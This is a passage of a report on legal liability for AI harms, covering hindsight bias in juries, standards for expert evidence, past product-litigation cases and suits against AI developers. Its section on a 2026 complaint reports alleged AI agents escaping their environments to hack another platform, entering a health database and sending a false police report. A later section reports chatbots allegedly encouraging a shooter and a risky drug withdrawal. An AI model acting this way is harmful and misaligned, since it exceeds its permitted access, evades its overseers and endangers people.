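Lempert thinks even the smaller figure is unreliable, because the two groups received different information. Only the people judging beforehand read that most derailments did little damage, and that a train of about a hundred cars often included only one carrying detergent, the cargo most likely to harm the river. The people judging afterwards were told that a court had already found the railway negligent, which suggested that the accident had been foreseeable. Some of the first group may also have voted for the railway because they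 disliked the government giving orders to private companies.

Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, called Lempert's account of their research "confusing and incorrect". Lempert's objection to the materials still seems serious. It does not apply to the drawbridge experiment, so the evidence that hindsight affects verdicts does not depend on the railway case. But the railway figures are a poor guide to how much hindsight affects punitive damages.

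The oil company Exxon helped fund the research. A jury had ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and Hastie and Viscusi recommended taking such decisions away from juries. Lempert vouches for Hastie's integrity but points out that a company can distort the evidence available to policymakers just by choosing which questions to fund.

One odd result bears directly on the Hand formula. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. Some participants read that the accident did $24 million of damage, and others that it did only $240,000. At the lower figure, the repair would have cost more than the damage even if the accident had been certain. Yet 66% of the participants given that figure ruled against the railway, compared with 68% of those given the higher one. Hastie and Viscusi conclude that jurors were not comparing costs with benefits. Lempert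 replies that the proper comparison uses the damage the railway should have expected, and that jurors may have thought the company was lucky the damage was so small. Nobody asked the participants how much damage they would have expected, so the data cannot settle the point.

Injuries to people may affect jurors differently from damage to property. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021), a review chapter, describes an experiment in which mock jurors used the severity of an injury to help decide whether the defendant was liable, though in theory severity should affect only the amount of compensation. In general, the worse the injury, the more responsible people hold the person who caused it.

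### Whether judges do better

Under SB 1047, a judge would have decided whether to stop a release and probably whether to impose penalties, so it matters whether judges resist hindsight bias better than juries. Hastie and Viscusi think they do, because judges' verdicts against the railway rose by only 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They concede that the increase would almost certainly have been significant in a larger sample.

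Lempert reads the same figures differently. The accident raised the average estimate of the danger by similar amounts, 16 percentage points for the judges and 19 for the mock jurors. The judges differed mainly in thinking an accident less likely even before it happened. Judges who sign up for a course on law and economics may also be friendlier to business than most, and some were appellate judges, who do not preside over trials.

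The judges' low rate of punitive verdicts is also weak evidence of how they would apply a reasonable-care standard, because the demanding test for punitive damages seems to have kept most of them from awarding any. With $24 million at stake, the $2.3 million repair was worth making if the probability of an accident exceeded 9.6%. Before the accident, 21 of 47 judges estimated the probability at 15% or more, and another 16 said 10%, just above that threshold. After the accident, 35 of 47 estimated it at 15% or more. If the judges had decided whether the railway was negligent by applying the Hand formula to their own estimates, about three-quarters would have ruled against it after the accident.

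*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) also suggests that judicial experience gives limited protection against hindsight bias. The study tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment. For hindsight bias, the researchers described a case that had gone to appeal, told different judges different outcomes, and asked which outcome had been most likely. Judges tended to pick the one they had been told. They did somewhat better than lay people on two of the five errors, but not on hindsight bias. However, this test involved predicting an appeal, which is a different task from judging an accident.

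Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a later study that found hindsight bias in judges' decisions about negligence itself. It says this is probably because people who want to know why something happened look for facts that pointed towards it and give little weight to facts that pointed the other way. In an AI case, one engineer's email predicting the failure would stand out, while fifty other warnings that came to nothing might barely be mentioned.

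Viscusi's own surveys suggest that judges assess risk somewhat better than jurors. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2001) reports that almost 500 jury-eligible people often misapplied the rules of negligence, and that state judges made fewer errors about risk and were less inclined to demand that a company eliminate it. The jury-eligible participants made especially large errors in cases that combined a low probability with a large loss. His *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* (1999), a survey of almost 100 judges, found that they had trouble with those cases too. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case of this kind, so having a judge decide instead of a jury would help least in the cases with the highest stakes.

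### Companies that put a price on safety

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether a company does better in court if it has carefully applied the Hand formula and put its reasoning in writing. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each considered a car accident. In some versions the manufacturer had analysed the risk and decided that a safety improvement was not worth its cost, and in others it had done no analysis.

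Participants generally awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed cost against risk, and even a sound analysis did not make such awards less likely. The awards were also larger when the company had put a higher value on a human life. Viscusi thinks participants used the company's figure as an anchor, or starting point, for setting the award. A manufacturer that used the relatively high values adopted by government agencies faced larger awards, even though those values gave it reason to spend more on safety.

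Viscusi's explanation is that jurors compare a part that costs 50 cents per car with a person who died because it was missing, rather than comparing total costs with expected benefits.

A document showing that an AI developer did what the Hand formula requires may be the riskiest one it has. Suppose the manager in the earlier example had written that the $60 million safeguard was left out because it would prevent only $2 million of expected harm. If the estimate was honest and well supported, the memo is good evidence of reasonable care. But after a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, jurors might read it as a decision to let patients die to save money. The annual risk statement that SB 1047 would have required from a senior executive could have had the same effect. This adds to the incentive to stay silent. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) blames the courts'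 hostility to such analyses for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before its 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches, and proposes giving the analyses legal protection.

The experiment covered only manufacturers that had identified a danger and declined to fix it. A developer that records an alarming estimate and then pays for the safeguard is in a much better position, but Viscusi did not test that case. He also did not test a risk assessment that the law required the company to write, which jurors might find less cold-blooded. In a later pair of experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that the size of awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

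In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, MacCoun argues that experiments like these can show that a bias exists but not how large it would be in a courtroom. He thinks groups may be somewhat less prone to the bias than individuals, and that a good closing argument by the defence could reduce it.

### Bias or learning

Part of the difference between foresight and hindsight estimates may be sensible, because an accident is some evidence that the risk was high. In the drawbridge case, suppose an unbiased person thinks there is a 70% chance that the yearly risk of a flood is 5% and a 30% chance that it is 15%. A flood in the first winter should raise that person's average estimate of the risk from 8% to about 10.6%, just above the break-even point.

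However, a careful city would have had only the 8% figure. The jurors were told to use the earlier information, but either they could not do so or they thought it unfair to the bakery.

Lempert adds that an accident can reveal what an expert organisation should have noticed. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a lay person could not have said whether NASA was careless to launch in cold weather. Afterwards, investigators found the cause, and anyone could ask whether NASA's engineers should have foreseen it. A juror who becomes more critical of NASA for that reason has learned something relevant to the legal question. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, similarly treats outcomes as possible evidence of how good a decision was, and criticises courts for handling such evidence in a "scattershot fashion".

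Lempert suggests that a better test for bias would use a risk whose size everyone knows. If 20 million people have received a vaccine and one in 50,000 has had a serious reaction, one more reaction gives a jury no new information about the risk, so any increase in the jury's estimate would be an error. He suspects that such a well-established rate would protect jurors from hindsight bias. Frontier AI has no such rate, which leaves more room both for bias and for real learning from an accident.

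### Remedies

Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier experiments found that telling people about hindsight bias, urging them to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers had all failed. The techniques that partly worked made people write down reasons why events might have turned out otherwise. In Kamin and Rachlinski's own experiment, the judge only asked jurors to think about such alternatives. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that would require jurors to list the alternatives, but they did not test one. More elaborate guidance can also fail. Participants in Viscusi's 2002 study were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions designed to produce economically sensible punitive awards.

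Some evidence supports splitting a trial into stages, usually so that the jury decides on liability before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski cite two studies in which this may have reduced the blame juries placed on defendants. Splitting the trial would address the problem of severity described above, but jurors would still know that an accident had occurred. Hiding the accident itself, which two scholars have proposed for malpractice cases, would be a more complete solution. It would not work after an AI catastrophe, because every potential juror would have heard about the catastrophe and some would have lived through it.

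Courts could instead ask jurors to compare the company's conduct with the customary precautions in its industry, leaving probabilities aside. SB 1047, which called for comparing a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, would have pushed courts in this direction. Hastie and Viscusi mention the idea but warn that hindsight might also distort judgments about custom, and they call for experiments before anyone relies on it.

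Viscusi also recommends that expert risk analysts assist judges with complex cases. This would probably improve the arithmetic, but courts would still have to decide which experts to appoint in a field as divided as AI. The analysts would also know about the accident, so hindsight could bias them too.

Relying on deliberation would require no reform, since real juries already deliberate. Lempert thinks jurors who are warned about hindsight might remind one another of it during deliberation. That is plausible, but neither the drawbridge nor the railway experiment tested it.

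### How far the results carry over to AI

Jorge Monroy of Verdict Insight Partners expects hindsight to hurt defendants in AI cases because jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate (*How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*). This is a practitioner's opinion, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the research on floods and railways.

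A real trial over an AI disaster would differ from these experiments in ways that could help either side. The students in the drawbridge case knew the cost of the precaution, the size of the loss and the exact probability at which the city became liable. Jurors in an AI case would have to work out all three from conflicting testimony, and the probability at which the developer became liable might be 0.3% or much less. Most people find it hard to tell 0.3% from 0.03%, and even harder to remember which seemed right before the disaster.

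Disagreement among experts could count against the developer. People generally prefer a known risk of 2 in 1,000 to an even chance that the risk is 1 or 3 in 1,000, although the average is the same. Hastie and Viscusi infer that juries will be especially harsh on companies that took ambiguous risks. They think juries should instead be more lenient in these cases, because precautions are hardest to choose when nobody knows the odds. Lempert answers that society often demands extra care with novel risks, as it does with new drugs, and that leniency would reward companies for not finding out how large the risks are. He also notes that most juries in cases about tobacco and the morning sickness drug Bendectin found for the defendants, so jurors do not automatically punish companies for well-publicised dangers.

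The developer would have an advantage that the city and the railway lacked. Lempert suspects that jurors who spend weeks hearing evidence of how things looked beforehand could recover much of that perspective. There is an unusual amount of such evidence about AI, because experts have been publishing numerical forecasts, with dates on them, for years. A defence lawyer could show the jury that respected forecasters put the danger at a fraction of 1% in the month the model was released. The plaintiff's lawyer could produce other forecasts from the same month that put it at 10% or more, and hindsight may well influence which forecasts the jurors believe.

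## How courts have ruled when experts disagreed about a risk

Before jurors hear either side's forecast, a judge must decide whether it is reliable enough to count as expert evidence. Federal judges use a test that came out of long litigation over a morning-sickness drug. The court cases over that drug and a few other products that divided experts are some of the best evidence on how courts would handle a dispute about AI.

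### What a judge lets the jury hear

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court required federal judges to screen scientific testimony. A judge should ask whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it, though no single answer is decisive. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) added that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to experts who rely on skill and experience, such as engineers.

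Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. Since December 2023, it has stated expressly that the side calling an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and uses reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Some judges had been letting juries weigh testimony that had a weak basis, and the amendment was meant to stop this. The "more likely than not" standard applies to these requirements, not to the size of the risk, so an expert may still testify about a one-in-a-thousand danger.

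Forecasts of an AI catastrophe do badly on most of the *Daubert* questions. In *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article about attempts to stop a particle collider, Johnson (2009) points out that testing a doomsday theory is absurd, because only the disaster could confirm it and years of safe operation would not refute it. Forecasters' error rates can be measured on short-run questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on those questions did not correlate with long-run estimates of risk. Experts also disagree about the danger, so no estimate of it is generally accepted.

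A plaintiff could answer that careful people use expert judgment when they lack data. Since the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used structured surveys of experts to estimate accident risks. *Kumho* also permits opinions based on experience if the expert is as rigorous in court as in professional practice.

A judge might well admit only part of an expert's testimony. Suppose the victims of the cyberattack in the earlier example call an expert to testify that releasing the model carried a 1% chance of such an attack, and that the model broke into seven out of ten practice networks in tests before release. The judge could admit the test results and exclude the 1% estimate. The jury would then know what the model could do but would have to decide for itself how likely an attack was.

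The same ruling would exclude a sceptic's estimate of 0.01%, which also rests on judgment. But exclusion hurts the plaintiff more, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and a judge can end a case before trial if the plaintiff has no admissible expert on a point that needs one. Disagreement among experts therefore tends to help the developer at this stage, even if hindsight bias hurts the developer later.

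Plaintiffs can get around this problem in two ways. They can offer a forecast only to show that the company had been warned, in which case it matters less whether the forecast was sound. They can also quote the company's own statements, which federal rules generally allow as evidence against it without meeting the standard for expert testimony. For example, plaintiffs could quote a chief executive who publicly put the danger at 25%, even though a judge might not accept the same estimate from a hired expert.

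Many of the suits against AI companies are in California's state courts, which do not follow *Daubert* but also exclude speculative expert testimony. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert whose estimates of a small dental-implant company's lost profits varied far less than estimates of AI risk do. His estimates ranged from about $200 million to more than $1 billion, depending on how innovative the jury thought the company was.

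### Bendectin

Merrell and its successors sold Bendectin in the United States from 1956, and more than 30 million women around the world took it for nausea in pregnancy. Some of them had children with birth defects, as did some women who had not taken the drug, and by the late 1970s families had begun to sue. In May 1983 a jury in Washington, D.C., awarded $750,000 to Mary Oxendine, who was born with a malformed arm. Two weeks later the company stopped making the drug, citing the cost of lawsuits and insurance, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not asked it to stop.

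Juries got the science wrong in some cases but not all. In 1985 a federal judge in Cincinnati combined about 1,100 claims and had a jury decide only whether the drug caused birth defects. He kept visibly injured children out of the courtroom, and the jury found for the company. Two years later, another Washington jury awarded $95 million to a single family. An appeals court overturned that verdict in 1990, and in 1996 a judge set aside Oxendine's award too.

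*Daubert* was itself a Bendectin case. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and unpublished reanalyses of the human data. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to apply the new test. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit excluded the families' experts again.

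Later research supported the company. A 1994 analysis that pooled the human studies found no increase in birth defects among the children of women who had taken the drug, and the national rate of birth defects did not fall after sales ended. The company had won most of its trials, and judges had overturned its largest defeats, but the cost and uncertainty of defending the cases had led it to stop selling the drug. American women then had no approved drug for the condition for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name in 2013.

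### Silicone breast implants

Dow Corning and other manufacturers began selling silicone implants in the 1960s, before federal law required proof that medical devices were safe. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded Maria Stern about $1.7 million, most of it in punitive damages, after her lawyers found internal documents suggesting that Dow Corning had tested its implants poorly and kept quiet about problems. In December 1991 another San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million for connective tissue disease. The following month the FDA called for a moratorium on the implants, and it soon restricted them mainly to reconstructive surgery. It did so because the manufacturers had not shown that the implants were safe, not because it had found them dangerous.

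Breast implant manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.2 billion in the spring of 1994, before the first large controlled study was published. That study, which Mayo Clinic researchers published in June, compared 749 women who had implants with about twice as many who did not, and found no increase in connective tissue disease. More than 400,000 women registered for the settlement, far more than it could pay, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. The company emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 after committing more than $2 billion to claimants.

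The judge overseeing the federal cases had meanwhile appointed four neutral scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not link implants to these diseases. The Institute of Medicine agreed in 1999, though it found that ruptures and painful scarring were common. The FDA let silicone implants back on the general market in 2006. It has since connected implants, mainly those with textured surfaces, to a rare lymphoma, which is a serious danger but a different one from the diseases alleged in the lawsuits that bankrupted Dow Corning. One manufacturer recalled its textured models in 2019.

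The early juries may have been right that Dow Corning was careless, since it put a device into hundreds of thousands of people with little testing. But the verdicts were wrong about causation, and proof of the company's bad conduct probably made the weak medical evidence more persuasive. The same could happen to an AI developer that skipped its safety tests and was then sued over a harm its model had not caused.

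### Asbestos

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas for 33 years and died in 1970 of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. A jury awarded his widow about $79,000. A federal appeals court upheld the award in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), and thousands of other workers then sued. The court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, keep up with the research and test its products.

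Doctors had linked asbestos to lung disease by the 1930s, but regulators set no enforceable exposure limit for most American workplaces until 1971. Lawsuits revealed that companies had helped make the danger seem more doubtful than it was. In 1977 plaintiffs' lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s in which one asbestos company's president wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Several companies had paid for animal research on condition that they could approve what was published.

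Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, counted about 730,000 claimants and $70 billion in costs by 2002. The litigation compensated many people who were not yet ill and paid others late or too little. But it exposed a real danger, and courts would have had to wait a very long time for the companies to concede the science. Whether experts appear to disagree depends partly on who holds the data, and AI developers hold most of the data about their own models.

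A later case suggests that scientists should assess a disputed risk before the parties resolve injury claims. A West Virginia farmer sued DuPont in 1999 over his dying cattle, and his lawyer discovered that the company had been releasing PFOA, an unregulated chemical used to make Teflon, into the local water. In a settlement approved in 2005, DuPont and some 70,000 residents agreed to let three epidemiologists decide which diseases the chemical probably caused. The panel took seven years and found a probable link to six diseases but not to dozens of others. DuPont and a company it had spun off then settled about 3,500 claims for $671 million.

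That worked because scientists could study tens of thousands of exposed people. In all of these cases, experts disagreed about whether a product caused a disease, and studying more patients eventually gave better answers. After an AI disaster, experts would mostly argue about how likely the disaster had looked beforehand, and no panel could settle that by collecting more cases.

### Asking a court to stop a collider

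Courts have also heard requests to prevent a disputed catastrophe. CERN, a European research organisation, smashes subatomic particles together in the Large Hadron Collider, under the Swiss–French border. A few critics feared that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Nearly all physicists who studied the question ruled this out.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 over CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They accepted that scientists had competing theories, and the court never had to choose between them. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the only possible basis for the case was a law that requires an environmental study before any "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than 10% of its construction cost, and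 had no vote on CERN's council. The judge ruled that this was not a major federal action and dismissed the case that September. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but belonged in the political process.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason. Its short ruling, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), held that Wagner had no standing (the right to bring the case) because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. The court added that, even if it were, the American government did not control the collider, and CERN had never been properly served. In Europe, as Johnson recounts, CERN's treaty immunity stood in the way of a Swiss suit, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a brief email that gave no reasons.

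Only a German court said much about the risk. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to use its influence at CERN to limit the collider's energy until somebody had disproved the danger. In BVerfG (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. For an apocalyptic event, scientists must have practically ruled out the possibility. That test leaves out the cost of the precaution, so on its face it is stricter than the Hand formula.

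The complainant lost because she had not shown that there was a danger. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), in translation, as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". To give a coherent account, the court explained, someone who warns of a disaster must engage with the arguments against it, describe a mechanism that others could check independently, and do more than point out that nobody has refuted the warning. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it. The court distinguished its earlier nuclear power cases, in which nobody had denied that radioactivity kills and the dispute was over whether engineers could contain it.

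Warnings about AI would meet this standard more easily. Specialists have described how a model might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and evaluators can test whether a model has the necessary skills. But the German court also held that judges cannot decide a scientific controversy themselves. If the government has considered the serious opinions and assessed the risk responsibly, a court will normally accept its conclusion. So a claimant who showed a credible danger might get a proper investigation but not a ban.

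### Johnson's way of weighing a disputed doomsday

Johnson thinks courts should decide cases in which experts disagree about a risk, but sees two ways for them to fail. Scientists will be left to judge the safety of their own experiments if courts always find a procedural reason to dismiss, and anybody can halt research that is too complicated for a judge to follow if courts always choose safety.

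A court needs the power to forbid conduct merely because it is careless. American judges rarely use that power, partly because regulators and the police usually deal with dangerous behaviour first. Johnson's best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto a train. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side, and the trial judge refused because a fatal slide was improbable. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

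Taken literally, that sentence would forbid driving. Johnson also relies on a generous test for temporary injunctions, which requires a plaintiff only to raise serious questions and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in its favour. But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in federal court to show that irreparable harm is likely, a standard that a one-in-a-million chance of the end of the world would hardly meet.

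Johnson doesn't expect the Hand formula to help either. If the loss of humanity is infinitely bad, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero and infinite when it is one in a trillion, yet a physicist might describe both as no significant risk. Finite values are hardly better. The judge and economist Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion and calculated that an American collider would cost society $100 million more than it was worth. When Johnson raised Posner's guess for the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million and lowered his guess for the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, the collider became worth $1.1 billion.

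That criticism is fair for a calculation whose result was so close to zero, but it matters less when every reasonable estimate leads to the same verdict.

Johnson would have judges examine how far they can trust the people offering reassurance. A court would ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly, how likely the calculations are to contain errors, whether groupthink could have stopped people from noticing a problem, and whether the experts have something to gain. Judges can use internal documents and cross-examination to answer these questions without understanding the physics.

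The public record counts against CERN. Physicists first argued that colliders were too weak to make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and then that the survival of certain stars proved them harmless. They stopped relying on each of the first two when the theory changed. Every major safety paper had an author with ties to a laboratory whose experiments were in question. Johnson also cites four physicists who had regarded a 1-in-5,000 chance of destroying the Earth as "comfortable".

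The approach makes mathematical sense. Suppose experts calculate a danger at one in a trillion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and if this one does, the true danger is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. However, the judge still needs to know how great the danger is if the experts are wrong, and Johnson's questions do not provide that figure. Most new technologies would also do badly on these questions, because the theory behind them is young and the people who understand it work on the technology. Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider, which has operated since 2010 without harming anyone.

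In a case about AI, the questions about theory and error would count against the developers, because their safety methods are new and change every year. The question about bias is harder to answer, because some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who run the companies, whereas the insiders at CERN said there was no danger. Those company leaders have a financial reason to play down the risk, but they may also benefit from making their products sound powerful.

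### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze development of the most advanced AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and of systems that improve themselves. A practice is generally "unlawful" under the statute if it breaks another law. Some California courts decide whether a practice is "unfair" by weighing its usefulness against the harm it does, which is similar to the comparison in the Hand formula.

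Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins its evidence with past incidents. It alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also alleges that companies' models entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

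The plaintiffs also cite the defendants' own statements. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They add that Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

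This case is stronger than the collider suits in several ways. The companies do business in California, they control the technology, and some harm has allegedly happened. Federal limits on standing do not bind a state court, although the Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that staff time an organisation had spent responding to the practice it was challenging could meet that requirement.

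The remedy is the weak point. A court could order a company to contain its agents better because some of them had escaped. To stop all frontier development, it would have to find that the total danger outweighs the models' possible benefits to medicine, science and their users. Amodei's 25% does not establish that because, like the survey figures, it covers the total danger, not how much a freeze at five American companies would reduce it while developers elsewhere continued. Californian judges can also refuse an injunction under this law if granting it would require them to do the work of a legislature or regulator. The companies will presumably point out that the state considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose to require disclosure.

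The day after the plaintiffs filed, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. If the court rules on the injunction, a judge without a jury will have to assess the disputed risk before any catastrophe, although reasonable-care liability was supposed to postpone that assessment.

### Injuries from chatbots

Courts have made more progress with harm to individuals. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of her claims go ahead, including negligence. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

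In a ruling of this kind, the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The court allowed Garcia to try to prove a lack of care but did not find that there had been one. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and those of families in several other states on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what a reasonable chatbot company would have done.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their allegations include the rushed safety testing described earlier. OpenAI has answered that Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed that November. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced another three, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight suits by state attorneys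 general in the same week. Many of their claims resemble the social media claims that Meta had recently settled.

Two other cases test the limits of duty and breach. In the first, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court agrees that there was no duty, its reasoning might protect developers whose models help terrorists. In the second, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. A jury could compare that schedule with what a competent doctor would have advised.

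As of early December 2026, no American jury seems to have decided whether a developer breached its duty of care in a case like these. The rulings so far suggest that ordinary negligence law can apply to AI companies and that judges will let plaintiffs look for evidence of carelessness, but they do not yet establish how much care is enough.

These cases also avoid the hardest part of the dispute about AI risk. Each concerns one person or a small group and has a transcript of what the model wrote. If the transcript is shocking, it may be enough for jurors to infer carelessness. Companies can also measure the danger. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A jury can ask what a reasonable company would do once it knew that figure, but developers have no comparable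 figure for a catastrophe that has never happened.

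## Whether liability discourages innovation: evidence from other industries

Fear of lawsuits can drive a harmless product off the market, as it did when Merrell stopped selling Bendectin. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and critics of AI liability expect useful models and research to disappear in the same way.

Liability is supposed to stop some projects. If a developer holds back a model because it would help criminals attack hospitals, the law has worked. To show a harmful chill, critics have to show that society loses more from forgone research, products and open releases than it gains from the harm prevented. Suppose a new law leads AI companies to cancel ten projects, each worth $20 million to society before subtracting any harm, for a total loss of $200 million. The law was worth having if those projects would have caused $300 million of harm, but not if they would have caused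 only $50 million. Most of the available studies measure something like the cancelled projects and provide much less evidence about the harm.

### Research spending and patents

In the 1980s the typical large American manufacturer seems to have responded to liability by doing more research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared companies' research spending with their liability costs. At the average liability cost, the effect was to raise research intensity (roughly, the share of sales spent on research) by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs and turned negative only at very high ones. A company has a reason to design safer products if it expects some lawsuits, but it may do better to leave the market if it expects enough of them.

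*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) notes that industries with fast technological change also had high liability costs relative to sales, but the direction of cause is uncertain because inventive companies may attract more lawsuits. Viscusi nevertheless thinks courts treat new products too harshly. He asked state judges to choose, on behalf of a drug company, between an old drug with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a new one with a best estimate of 1 in 150,000 but a possible range from zero to 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% chose the old one. Those judges explained that people blame a company less for a familiar danger. A developer replacing an older system with a safer but less familiar AI model could meet the same attitude.

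Medical malpractice law is a closer match for a reasonable-care statute, because doctors are liable for negligence. Many American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering. Using data from 1985 to 2005, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) found that the caps were associated with about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments, whereas we would expect more patents if liability discouraged invention. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments showed no such drop. The drop was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue most often.

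Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely, and inventors supply it. Hospitals and banks that feared lawsuits over AI might similarly pay for better testing and monitoring tools. However, the caps had no significant effect on the most valuable patents, measured by citations from later patents, so liability seems to have encouraged useful improvements more than breakthroughs.

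### Suppliers that stopped selling

Medical implants provide the best evidence that liability can seriously discourage innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each joint and had earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

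Other suppliers, including DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, stopped selling materials for permanent implants, especially as lawsuits over silicone breast implants grew. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers. Suppliers gave up little by leaving, since implants brought in a tiny fraction of their revenue.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, because the failures of those products might have discouraged inventors. Patents on the remaining implants still fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. Foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers, cut their patenting much less than American ones, and the number of implant operations did not drop noticeably.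 Both facts suggest that a shortage of materials was an important cause of the decline. The suppliers' own innovation did not fall, because they had plenty of other customers for new polymers.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a supplier leave a lawsuit early if its material was not defective and it took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patents returned to their earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years. They did not rise above that level, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed. The act may not fully explain the recovery, since implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered them stronger guarantees.

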